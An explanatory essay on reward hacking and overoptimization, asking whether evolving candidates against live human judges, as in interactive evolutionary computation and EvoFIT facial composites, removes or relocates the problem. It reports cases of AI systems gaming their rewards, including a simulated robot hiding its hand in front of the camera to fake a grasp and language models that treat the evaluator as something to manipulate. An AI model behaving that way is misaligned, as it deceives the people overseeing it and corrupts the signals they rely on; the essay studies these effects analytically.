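# Does optimizing directly against live human judges avoid reward hacking or relocate it?

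## Reward models, overoptimization and evolution by human choice

Developers often want an AI system to do something that nobody can write down as a formula, such as giving a helpful answer or walking naturally. People can usually recognise a good result, so developers collect human judgements and train the system to earn favourable ones. Asking a person about every output would cost too much, so developers fit a second program, called a reward model, to past judgements and train the system to score well on it. The reward model makes mistakes, and a system that searches hard for high scores tends to find those mistakes.

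Interactive evolutionary computation (IEC), an older technique dating from the 1980s, uses a live human judge instead of a reward model. A computer shows a person a small set of candidates, such as pictures or robot movements. The person picks the best, and the computer breeds the next set from those picks. The search has no reward model to exploit, but it may still exploit the judge.

### How a reward model is trained

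The method that later work on language models built on comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, who applied it to simulated robots and Atari games. A person watches two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and says which is better. A neural network gives every clip a score, and training adjusts the network until its scores account for the person's choices under this rule:

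P(A preferred to B) = exp(score of A) / (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

The rule is called the Bradley–Terry model, and it is closely related to the Elo rating used in chess. Only the difference between the two scores matters. A clip that is one point ahead should win about 73 percent of comparisons, and a clip three points ahead about 95 percent. Christiano and colleagues also assumed that people answer at random a tenth of the time, since human raters still make mistakes when the right answer is obvious.

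The network's score then serves as the reward in ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts behaviour by trial and error to increase the reward. Meanwhile, people keep comparing new clips, and the network keeps training on their answers.

Christiano and colleagues called having a person supply the reward directly "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. They used human comparisons to train a reward model instead, and estimated that this reduced the overall human effort by a factor of roughly a thousand. Teaching a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time. For an Atari game, 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing.

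Developers train language models by the same procedure, with an extra step at the start. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe the standard sequence in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first fine-tune the model on answers written by people. Annotators then compare pairs of the model's own answers, which is much easier than writing an ideal answer, and developers fit a reward model to the comparisons. Finally, developers use reinforcement learning to increase the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. A model that drifts too far may exploit weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

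### When the score and the goal part company

Researchers call that exploitation reward hacking. A system scores well on a proxy, the measurable signal it optimizes in place of the real aim, without delivering what people meant the signal to measure. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, under which a proxy is hackable if one behaviour scores higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. In the paper's example, an owner values three clean rooms equally but rewards a cleaning robot only for the attic. A robot that cleans only the attic then outscores one that cleans the bedroom and the kitchen, although the second does twice as much good.

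That standard is very strict. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system may choose among all possible behaviours, including randomised ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when one of them is constant and so useless as a guide. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan instead define reward hacking as occurring only when the optimized system earns less true reward than the system it started from. One of their examples is a traffic controller with average speed as its proxy, which has automated cars block the motorway on-ramps so that traffic already on the motorway flows freely while the cars on the ramps stand still. On this definition, a flawed proxy can be safe to optimize a little but become dangerous if optimized heavily.

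Overoptimization means optimizing a proxy past the point where further optimization makes the real result worse. Christiano and colleagues saw it when they collected comparisons only at the start of training. In Pong, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same volley over and over. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, and further training optimized only that part.

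Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more human judgements than they could afford to measure the effect properly. They used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

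They optimized in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. In both cases the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. For best-of-n the gold score followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the optimized system's answers have moved from the original system's. The constant α sets the early gain and β the later damage, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and is back at its starting value at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning the curve was d(α − β log d). Gao and colleagues settled on the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then tested it up to 60,000, and it held.

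Larger proxy models had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More labels also helped, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. In this set-up, penalizing the model for drifting from its starting point did not improve the result at any given distance, and had much the same effect as stopping early.

One calculation in the same paper bears on live judging. If developers split the optimization into k rounds and retrain the reward model on fresh labels before each, then under some simplifying assumptions the final gold score rises by β·d·log k, while the α term stays the same. More frequent retraining therefore repairs only part of the damage. Gao and colleagues expected the formula to break down once the rounds became very short, so it may not hold when every candidate gets a fresh judgement.

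The problem persists with newer models. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The best true gain grew only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, a quantity that rose by about 40 percent as the data grew 500-fold. According to their theory, once the divergence exceeds roughly the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons, further optimization has no more information to use and risks doing harm. Like Gao and colleagues, they used a model in place of people, and they left the test with human preferences to later work.

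A reward model's errors can be mundane. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) traces one case of overoptimization to a reward model that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) concludes from its experiments that reward hacking results from optimizing proxies with capable models, regardless of the particular training choices.

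### Evolution with a person choosing

Evolutionary computation is a family of search methods modeled on biological evolution. A program keeps a population of candidates, each coded as numbers or symbols that serve as its genes, and scores them with a formula called the fitness function. It then recombines the genes of the high scorers, adds small random changes, and scores the offspring in turn. Interactive evolutionary computation (IEC) keeps these steps, but a person does the scoring. In *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a survey of about 250 papers, Takagi (2001) defined it as evolutionary computation "whose fitness function is replaced by a human user".

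SBART, one of the systems in the survey, is a program for breeding pictures. Each picture comes from a mathematical expression that computes the colour of every pixel. The program displays 20 pictures, the user selects the ones they like, and the program breeds 20 new expressions from those behind the chosen pictures. This repeats until a picture satisfies the user, who never needs to see the mathematics. Other systems ask the user to rate each candidate on a scale instead of giving a yes or no.

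Takagi traced the research of the 1990s to a program that the British zoologist Richard Dawkins wrote for his 1986 book *The Blind Watchmaker*. It drew branching stick figures called biomorphs, with nine genes controlling features such as the number and angle of the branches. In *Richard Dawkins reflects on the development of Watchmaker Suite*, Dawkins recalls that a parent figure sat in the middle of the screen, surrounded by its mutated offspring (he remembered eight, but there were fourteen). The user clicked on one, and it became the parent of the next brood. Biomorphs were simpler than most later systems in that each had a single parent, so all variation came from mutation rather than recombination (Penguin, *Revived from near extinction*). Bullock (2006), in *The Invention of an Algorithmic Biology*, was interested in the division of labour. The computer generates variants blindly,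 the person only selects among them, and over time the drawings come to reflect that person's taste.

According to Kevin Kelly's account in *In the Library of Form*, a chapter of *Out of Control*, Dawkins hoped for willows, poplars and cedars but got insects, and was so excited that he skipped dinner to breed more of them. Kelly also describes a contest that shows how weak this kind of search can be when the user has a definite target. Dawkins offered $1,000 to anyone who could find a particular chalice-shaped biomorph again. Thomas Reed, a software engineer, found it in about 40 hours, but he spent 38 of them editing the genes directly and said he could never have found it by breeding.

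Artists took up the method first, and engineers followed. Takagi counted 42 papers up to 2000 on graphic art and animation, 29 on industrial design, 20 on searching databases, 17 on music, 16 on generating faces, and 14 each on fitting hearing aids and on robotics and control. In *Three Research Directions of Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (2018), he suggested using the method to learn about the judge by studying what the search produces, since a design shaped by someone's reactions reflects whatever that person reacts to. It could also reflect the judge's mistakes.

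Takagi's 2001 survey had already compared the two approaches. He wrote that the usual way to handle tasks that depend on human taste was to model the person's evaluations and build the model into the optimizer. IEC instead puts the person in the optimizer, as a black box. Takagi found this attractive because personal preference is hard to model perfectly, a difficulty that Gao and colleagues later measured.

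### What people want, what they say, and what a model predicts

What a person wants is the real aim, for instance a robot hand that is holding a ball. The person's verdict is what they say on seeing a candidate. A reward model's output is a prediction of that verdict. If all three are put on one scale, the total error of a reward model splits into two parts:

want − prediction = (want − verdict) + (verdict − prediction)

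*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls the left-hand side the proxy gap. Gao and colleagues measured only the second bracket on the right. They defined their gold model as the true objective, so its labels could not misrepresent that objective. Human labellers sometimes choose an option that only appears to match their intent, and Gao and colleagues named the omission of this error as the main limitation of their work.

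OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, a 2017 post about the work of Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object. It instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, which OpenAI says tricked the people comparing clips into thinking it had a grip. Skalse and colleagues say the same behaviour tricked the reward model. Both accounts can be right, because a reward model that predicted the evaluators perfectly would also have rewarded the fake grasp, as would a live judge looking through the same camera. OpenAI's remedy fits this reading, since it added visual cues to the scene so that people could see where the hand was.

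Using a live judge removes the second bracket, because no model has to predict the judge's verdicts. Dropping the reward model without adding a live judge leaves that bracket in place. Some methods, the best known being direct preference optimization, do without a reward model and train a language model directly on a stored set of comparisons. But nobody judges the new answers as they appear, so verdicts on old answers still have to stand in for verdicts on new ones. Rafailov and colleagues, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), found that such methods also overoptimize, along the same curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning.

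The question about live judges is therefore about the first bracket, namely whether what people want keeps improving as a search selects harder on what they say. If it does, live judging avoids reward hacking. If verdicts keep rising while the real result stalls or gets worse, the hacking has moved from the reward model to the human judge. Telling these cases apart requires a test of the result that played no part in the selection, such as a sensor that registers whether the hand is touching the ball.

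Some uses of IEC have no such test and don't need one. Dawkins wanted trees, but he chose insects and was delighted, and it would be odd to say he was fooled. When the aim is simply to please the person choosing, their verdict hardly differs from what they want, but the two can differ for a hearing aid, which has to make speech intelligible, or for an answer that has to be true.

Even when a good outside measure shows no reward hacking, the result needs careful interpretation, because the strength of the search matters as much as the quality of the judge. Gao and colleagues let a proxy choose among as many as 60,000 answers to a prompt. Takagi estimates that people usually tire after 10 or 20 generations, which at 20 pictures a screen is at most 400 pictures. A judge who is never fooled in 400 pictures may just not have seen one that would fool them.

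## Theory: which errors disappear when the reward model is removed

A person judging a candidate can go wrong in two ways. Judge bias is a stable tendency to over- or underrate candidates with a certain feature, such as a confident tone, and a second look at the candidate does not remove it. Judge noise is the part of a verdict that changes from one viewing to the next. A reward model makes errors of its own, so the two signals look like this:

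live verdict = true value + judge bias + judge noise

model's score = true value + judge bias + model error

Human bias affects both training against a reward model and training against live judges, because a reward model learns to predict people's verdicts, including their mistakes. Noise mostly averages out when developers fit a model to many comparisons. The remaining noise becomes part of the model error, along with the effects of missing data and an imperfect network. Liu and colleagues stress that the comparisons are noisy, subjective and vary between raters.

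Replacing the model with a live judge therefore removes the model error and leaves the bias where it was. It also puts fresh noise into every choice. (All this supposes that the live judge has the same biases as the people who supplied the training data. Someone with different tastes would have different biases, but would still have some.)

### Choosing the best of 16

As a hypothetical example, suppose that true value, bias, noise and model error are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. Across candidates, true value has a standard deviation of 1, bias 0.5, noise 0.5 and model error 1. A search produces 16 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score.

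Variances of independent quantities add up. The live verdict has a variance of 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5 and so a standard deviation of 1.22, while the model's score has a variance of 2.25 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest of 16 normal draws lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, according to the table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. Each part of the score contributes to the winner in proportion to its variance:

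expected amount in the winner = 1.77 × variance of the part / standard deviation of the score

| Part of the winning score | Reward model chooses | Live judge chooses |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1.18 | 1.44 |
| Judge bias | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| Model error | 1.18 | none |
| Judge noise | none | 0.36 |
| Total | 2.65 | 2.16 |

A candidate picked at random would have an expected true value of zero, so both methods do better than chance. The live judge's winner has about 22 percent more true value than the reward model's winner, but also about 22 percent more bias, because removing the model error leaves a cleaner signal and the search then selects more strongly for both. With either method, the winner has four units of true value for each unit of bias. That ratio depends only on how much value and bias vary among the candidates, so measuring the judge's opinion more accurately cannot improve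 it. Averaging the verdicts of four people who share the same bias would halve the noise, and the winner would then have 1.54 units of true value and 0.39 of bias.

The live judge's advantage also depends on the figures chosen. A reward model whose error had a standard deviation of 0.5 would do exactly as well as one live judge, and a more accurate model would do better. Even the poor model in the table can match the live judge, reaching a true value of 1.44, if it scores about 40 candidates instead of 16. Having a program score 40 candidates costs far less than having a person judge 16.

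### Why winners disappoint

The live judge's winner gets a verdict of 2.16 on average but is worth only 1.44. Part of that gap would exist even if the judge had no bias. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied decision-makers who estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the highest estimate. Even if each estimate is right on average, the chosen option is on average worth less than its estimate, because overestimated options are more likely to be chosen.

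Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the expected overestimate of the chosen option cannot be negative. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as that of the truly best option, or it would not have been chosen, and its true value is no higher. Its overestimate is therefore at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero. In practice, the expected overestimate is usually positive.

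If three options have the same true value, the winner's estimate is too high by 0.85 of the standard deviation of the estimates. With ten options the excess is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, though more slowly than Smith and Winkler first thought. Their 2007 *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* reports an error in their simulation. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54, not 0.22.

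This matters for interactive evolution because offspring of the same parent tend to look alike. As a population converges, the differences in true value shrink while the judge's noise stays the same. Suppose that late in a run the standard deviation is 0.2 for true value, 0.1 for bias and still 0.5 for noise. Keeping the best of 16 then adds only 0.13 of true value, and most of the winner's apparent lead comes from noise.

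Errors that affect all options equally do less damage. In Smith and Winkler's example of two equally good options whose estimates always err together, the average disappointment is zero. By the same reasoning, a judge who overrates every option shown by the same amount does not favor the winner over its rivals.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to use Bayes' rule to shrink each estimate towards the value expected beforehand. In the worked example, the best guess at a candidate's true value is two-thirds of the live verdict, or four-ninths of the model's score. But as Ben-Haim points out, the calculation requires knowing the distributions of true value and error. When all the estimates are equally reliable, shrinking them also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it corrects people's expectations about the winner without finding a better one.

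So a winner that turns out worse than its original rating is weak evidence of reward hacking, and measuring it again can show why the rating was too high. If the same judge rates the winner again with fresh noise, the average rating drops from 2.16 to 1.80. An outside measure that shares neither the noise nor the bias gives 1.44. Only the second drop comes from the judge's bias, and at 1.44 the winner is still much better than a random candidate.

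### When more selection makes the result worse

In the worked example, judging more candidates always helps. The live judge's winner has a true value of 2.05 with 100 candidates and 2.24 with 200. Under these assumptions, a candidate's expected true value is always two-thirds of its verdict, so candidates with higher verdicts are better on average.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examined what happens if the errors are still normal but no longer independent of true value. Let a be the variance of true value, b the variance of the total error and c the covariance between them, which is negative if error tends to be high where value is low. Among candidates that score above a high threshold m, the expected true value is approximately

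m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

The denominator is the variance of the score, so it cannot be negative. True value can fall only if c is less than −a, which requires the error to vary more than true value does. In the worked example the error varies less, so no correlation between value and bias could make true value fall.

A stronger bias could make the live judge's choice worse than a random pick. Suppose the features that please the judge usually come at the expense of quality, so that the bias has a correlation of −0.8 with true value, and its standard deviation is 2. The judge's choice from 16 candidates then has an expected true value of −0.74 and an expected bias of 2.96. Selection lowers true value from the first round, so a small trial with an outside measure would reveal the problem. Overoptimization is harder to catch because early selection improves the result and later selection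 damages it. That reversal can't happen when all the variables are normally distributed and linearly related.

Majka and El-Mhamdi proved that, in the normal case, the correlation between score and true value goes to zero among the top scorers, even while their average true value keeps rising. Someone who looked only at the top scorers might find that the judges' scores hardly predicted quality and wrongly conclude that the selection had failed.

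As the score required for selection rises, the true value of the selected candidates can rise and then fall if extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution allows. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) models a score as true value plus an independent error. Suppose the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that the chance of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve, and true value has a sufficiently lighter tail. Expected true value then eventually returns to that of a random candidate as the required score rises, because an extremely high score is far more likely to come from a large error than from an excellent candidate. If the error has a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, expected true value rises without limit.

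These proofs do not depend on where the error comes from, so they apply to a live judge as much as to a reward model. Suppose that one candidate in a thousand contains a trick that always wins the judge's vote, that such candidates have a true value of zero on average, and that everything else is as in the worked example. With 16 candidates, a trick turns up only 1.6 percent of the time, and the winner's expected true value is 1.42, hardly lower than without the trick. With 100 candidates, it rises to 1.85. With 1,000 candidates, a trick is present 63 percent of the time, and the expected true value drops to 0.97.

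Kwa and colleagues note that, in reinforcement learning with a penalty for drift, a reward function with an upper limit prevents the failure. A limit would not help a person who picks the best item on the screen, because compressing the scale changes the winning margin but not which candidate wins.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, suggest that when errors follow a power law, a common heavy-tailed pattern, stricter selection can become counterproductive beyond a point that depends on the correlation between score and true value. They estimate that with a correlation of 0.9, that point comes at roughly the top 49 percent of candidates. Safely choosing the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. The live judge in the worked example has a correlation of 0.82 and does well only because its errors are normally distributed.

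They also describe a milder outcome. If true value has a ceiling and the error follows an exponential distribution, the average true value climbs to a plateau and stays there however high the scores go. This seems to fit tasks that a candidate can complete. For example, once a portrait resembles its subject perfectly, it can perhaps still score higher by becoming more striking, but the resemblance cannot improve.

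To check whether this theory describes real evaluators, Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, on tens of thousands of pieces of text. The scores looked mostly light-tailed, though one test was ambiguous. If the errors were also independent of true value, overoptimization should not have occurred, but Gao and colleagues had observed it in their own reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on true value. They did not test human judges.

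If a judge's error depends on true value, stricter selection can produce worse results even when the error has no heavy tails or overall bias. Kwa and colleagues give an example that fits a plausible human judge. True value again has a standard deviation of 1. The judge rates very good and very bad candidates perfectly, but verdicts on candidates within one standard deviation of the average contain random error with a standard deviation of 2. The judge is still right on average about candidates of every quality. If the search accepts only candidates with a verdict above 1, their average true value is 0.74. Raising the bar to 3 lowers that average to 0.34, because middling candidates with lucky verdicts far outnumber excellent ones.

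Errors that grow as true value falls are more dangerous. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a case in which further selection does unlimited harm, even though the error averages zero at every level of true value. Majka and El-Mhamdi found a case in which true value falls to its minimum. In both cases, the worst candidates are the most likely to be greatly overestimated, so strong enough selection ends up choosing them.

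Limited resources can produce the same kind of dependence. In an answer of fixed length, a sentence that flatters the reader takes the place of one that informs. This may not matter at first, because a search can please the judge by fixing faults that also make the answer worse, such as bad grammar. Once those faults are gone, every remaining way to please the judge may remove some information. A search could therefore improve the answer for many rounds before it began to damage it, even if the judge and the judge's bias stayed the same.

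### The kinds of Goodhart effect

These failures are examples of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. Its best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms, and removing the reward model affects them differently.

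The worked example is a case of regressional Goodhart. Selecting on an imperfect measure also selects for the difference between the measure and the goal, so a winner's true value falls short of its score. Manheim and Garrabrant say this is unavoidable with any inexact measure. A live judge reduces the shortfall, from 1.47 to 0.72 in the example, but only an infallible judge could eliminate it.

Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection reaches candidates so unusual that the old relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between regressional and extremal effects to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Manheim and Garrabrant give two causes. The first is an oversimplified model, learned from ordinary cases, that goes wrong outside their range. Much of a reward model's error is of this kind and disappears when the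 model is removed. The second is a change in the situation itself, as when the wind blows faster than an instrument was designed to measure and the readings come out too low. Human judgement may have similar limits, since people learn to read faces from real faces, and an evolutionary search can show them faces unlike any they have seen.

Causal Goodhart occurs when optimization acts on something that correlates with the goal without causing it. Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so a reward model may learn to treat length as a sign of quality, and optimizing against it then produces longer answers that are no better. Switching to a live judge removes this error if only the model relied on length, but if raters also prefer long answers because they look thorough, the live judge will keep rewarding length.

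Adversarial Goodhart requires another agent that deliberately exploits the measure for its own goals. An ordinary breeding program has no such agent, since the computer makes its changes blindly. But blind changes can still exploit a judge's weak point, because the variants the judge favours leave descendants. Manheim and Garrabrant mention evolution as a form of selection pressure. An AI system that can predict its evaluator's reactions doesn't have to wait for a chance mutation. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies. Wang and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe language models that treat the evaluator itself as something to manipulate. They see the evaluator's imperfection as the basic problem, whatever the source of the reward.

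### How hard a person can select

If errors get worse under strong selection, it matters how much selection a person can apply. One measure is the amount of information in the person's choices. Picking 1 of 16 candidates conveys at most 4 bits, because four yes-or-no answers can single out one item in 16. Twenty generations, at one pick each, therefore convey at most 80 bits.

Making an 80-bit choice from a single batch would take about 10²⁴ candidates, but the breeder has looked at only 320. Evolution can make such a choice with so few because each generation starts from the previous winner. The number of pictures a person has seen therefore understates how far the search could have gone, and some of the 320 may be pictures that would almost never turn up in a random sample.

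Work on language models usually measures selection by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the selected system and the original one. The unit is the nat, equal to about 1.44 bits. For best-of-n sampling, researchers have commonly used the formula

divergence = log n − (n − 1)/n nats

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from a short calculation. Take an output that beats a fraction u of all possible outputs. Keeping the best of n makes that output n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as before. At the very top, where u is 1, the factor is n, which accounts for the log n. Most winners are slightly below the top, and averaging over them takes off (n − 1)/n.

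For n = 16 the result is 1.84 nats, or 2.65 bits, less than the 4-bit maximum. A simple sum over 20 such rounds gives about 37 nats, compared with 10 nats for best-of-60,000, the largest test by Gao and colleagues. On paper, a person running a breeding program over 20 rounds selects harder than any best-of-n sampling in that study.

A breeding run achieves less pressure than the formula gives. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives a proof that the formula is only an upper limit. Its example is a system with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most raise the better output's probability from a half to nearly one, so the divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula keeps growing with the number of samples. The formula is accurate when the same output rarely comes up twice.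 If no output has a probability greater than δ, the error is at most 2n(n − 1)δ, which is less than 0.005 nats for 16 samples and a δ of one in 100,000. Long answers from a language model often meet that condition, but a late generation of near-identical pictures is more like the system with two outputs.

Breeding also loses some selection because each choice is partly noise. A person may choose redder pictures for five generations and bluer ones for the next five, using 40 bits of selection to end where they began. Mutation undoes some of the effect of earlier choices, and in small populations good genes can disappear by chance. The number of generations is therefore not enough to calculate how much selection actually took effect.

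Comparisons with language-model training are loose for further reasons. The 37 nats are the sum of 20 steps, each measured from a different parent population, so they are not the distance between the first generation and the last. A breeding run also produces one picture or design, whereas training changes a system's answers to every prompt it might receive.

A given number of nats of divergence doesn't raise the score by a fixed amount either. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that one of their reward models would score highly, then calculated the divergence needed for a language model to produce the best one 1 percent of the time. It was 13.35 nats, more than for best-of-60,000, yet the average score rose by only 0.026 points, because the language model would almost never have written that string by itself. But they also proved that when errors are heavy-tailed, a system can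 reach any average score, however high, with a divergence arbitrarily close to zero and still be no more useful than the system it started from.

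## Experiments with an outside check: evolved faces and hearing devices

People who breed candidates keep the ones they like, so they tend to see the run as successful, and detecting reward hacking requires an outside measure. Two uses of IEC provide one. When a witness evolves a picture of an offender, the goal is for other people to recognise the offender, so researchers can show the picture to people who know the face. Someone who evolves the settings of a hearing device wants to follow speech, so researchers can count the words they understand.

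### Evolving a face from memory

Police often ask witnesses to help build a facial composite, a picture of the offender's face. In older computer systems, witnesses choose eyes, a nose and a mouth from a library of parts, which people do badly because they perceive faces as wholes. EvoFIT, which British psychologists began developing in the late 1990s, instead shows witnesses complete faces, and they choose the ones that look most like the offender.

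The program generates its faces from a statistical analysis of 72 photographs of white men. The analysis turns each face into a list of numbers, so a random list produces the face of someone who doesn't exist. Frowd, Bruce and colleagues describe a typical session in *Evolving the memory of a criminal's face*. The witness picks a hairstyle, which the program puts on every face. They look at 72 face shapes, 18 to a screen, and select about six, then do the same with 72 textures, meaning the colouring of the skin, eyes, brows and mouth. The program mixes the numbers behind the selected faces, replaces about a tenth of them at random and displays a new set. The witness's favourite gets twice as many chances to be used in the mixing and also appears unchanged in the new set. After two or three rounds the witness settles on one face and can adjust it, for instance by moving the eyes closer together.

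In laboratory experiments, a volunteer studies a photograph of a stranger for a minute and then evolves a composite of the face, usually a day or two later. Other volunteers, who know the person in the photograph but took no part in the selection, then try to name the composite, as police would want the public to do. Their wrong answers also matter, because each would be a false lead in a real investigation.

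A low naming rate doesn't prove that the search exploited the witness, because the witness may remember the face poorly or the program may be unable to draw it. Frowd, Hancock and Carson (2004), in *EvoFIT*, ran into the second problem in their first test. Sixty people made composites of 30 celebrities, half of them with EvoFIT and half with E-FIT, an older kind of system. People named 10 percent of the EvoFIT composites and 17 percent of the E-FIT ones, after an adjustment for celebrities they didn't know. But EvoFIT built its faces from photographs of young men, so the people using it weren't shown faces old enough to match. The celebrities were 47 on average, while observers guessed the ages in the composites at about 32.

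EvoFIT's naming rate rose to 25 percent with younger celebrities and a photograph in view during the session. It fell to 3.6 percent when people worked from a two-day-old memory of a stranger, as real witnesses do. A better face model raised it to 8.5 percent in a similar test. The older systems had rates between zero and 3.7 percent under these conditions.

In the first test, the makers also estimated how good a likeness they had achieved. Their estimates correlated only weakly with the naming rate (0.26), which could easily be chance with 30 composites, and the number of generations did not predict naming either. This is weak evidence that the search had misled anyone, because each estimate came from a different person with their own idea of the scale. It does suggest caution about treating a maker's satisfaction as a sign of a good likeness. Yet the same paper cites a crime victim's satisfaction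 as evidence that EvoFIT worked in a real investigation. After three generations she had what she considered a very good likeness, and she reacted to it with strong emotion.

### The trouble with hair

People recognise a familiar face mainly by its internal features (the eyes, brows, nose and mouth). With a stranger's face, they depend much more on the hair. A witness is usually judging a stranger's face, while the people who later name the composite know the person it shows. The live judge and the people who provide the outside check therefore rely on different parts of the same picture.

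In *The psychology of face construction*, Pitchford, Frowd and colleagues (2011) blurred the hair, ears and neck while the maker selected faces, and added controls that alter a whole face at once, for example by making it look older or more honest. With both changes and a two-day delay, the naming rate was 24.5 percent, compared with 4.2 percent for a system based on separate features. Composites evolved with the hair fully visible had a rate below 5 percent, so choosing among whole faces had almost no advantage over choosing separate features until the developers blurred the hair.

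Blurring might have helped because hair misleads people, but it might also have removed a useful reminder of the face. In *Recovering faces from memory* (2012), Frowd, Skelton and colleagues ran three experiments to find out. Each used ten target faces, a delay of about a day and one composite of each target per condition.

In the first experiment, 40 students evolved composites of the faces of players in a Sunday football league, with the hair and other outer parts either clear or blurred at one of three levels. Thirty people who followed the team then tried to name the players from the composites. Half saw the whole composites, and half saw only the internal features.

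The second experiment used police officers as targets, and their colleagues tried to name the faces. Another 40 students evolved the faces without blur. Some saw hair similar to the target's, some the target's exact hair copied from the photograph, some his exact hair and shoulders, and the rest no outer parts.

The third experiment was closer to police work. Thirty people evolved the faces of professional footballers, and 48 football fans tried to name them. Each fan saw only one composite of each player, mixed with four computer-generated faces that depicted nobody. The experiment compared three methods: the standard one, which removed the blur before the final adjustments; one that kept the blur on longer; and one that hid the outer parts until the internal features were finished.

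| Experiment | What the maker saw around the face | Correct names, whole composite (%) | Correct names, internal features only (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clear hair | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | Low blur | 24.0 | 10.7 |
| 1 | Medium blur | 70.0 | 54.0 |
| 1 | High blur | 74.0 | 69.3 |
| 2 | Similar hair | 38.3 | 4.2 |
| 2 | Exact hair | 61.7 | 13.3 |
| 2 | Exact hair and shoulders | 82.5 | 39.2 |
| 2 | Nothing | not tested | 48.3 |
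| 3 | High blur, removed early | 22.7 | not tested |
| 3 | High blur, kept longer | 36.7 | not tested |
| 3 | Nothing until the end | 45.6 | not tested |

Naming rose with every increase in blur, although the last step, from 70 to 74 percent for whole composites, was too small to be reliable. Hiding everything also led to more naming than showing the target's real hair and shoulders, which no witness could supply. The rates in the first two experiments are unrealistically high, because each namer saw several composites of the same man and a good one could help them name the others. The rates are useful for comparing conditions within an experiment but not for predicting naming in a police investigation.

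The second experiment also shows that an outside measure can mislead when it tests more than what the selection produced. Colleagues named 38 percent of the composites made with similar hair from the whole face, but only 4 percent from the internal features alone. Nearly all the success came from the hair, which an experimenter had chosen, rather than from the internal features, which the makers had evolved. The earlier study by Frowd, Bruce and colleagues included an internal-features test for the same reason.

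In the third experiment, hiding the outer parts doubled the rate of correct names and reduced wrong ones from 28.1 to 17.5 percent. Nine of the ten footballers became easier to recognise, but Steven Gerrard became harder, and his rate of correct names fell from 33 to 13 percent. The benefit may have been exaggerated because makers in the two new conditions got a second chance to adjust the face, while those using the standard method had only one chance. The advantage of hiding the outer parts over keeping the blur on was not statistically significant.

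### Shortcut or distraction

EvoFIT gives every face on the screen the same hairstyle, so the search could not have produced better and better hair on the wrong face, as it would if hair were the simplest kind of perceptual shortcut. The hair must have interfered with the choice between faces in some other way.

Frowd and colleagues suggest that visible hair was a distraction. People who can see hair try to get it right, which leaves less attention for the eyes and mouth. If so, their choices become more random for the features where accuracy matters most. This would add noise to their judgments rather than a stable bias that the search could exploit.

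Distraction alone does not explain the second experiment very well. Exact hair presumably attracts as much attention as similar hair, yet it led to better internal features. Adding shoulders gave the makers even more to look at, yet the naming of internal features rose from 13 to 39 percent. These results fit better with another effect discussed in the paper, that a face's surroundings change its appearance. Long, bushy hair makes a face look wider. A witness who has chosen slightly too bushy hair might therefore prefer slightly too narrow faces in every round, and breeding would build this judge bias into the composite.

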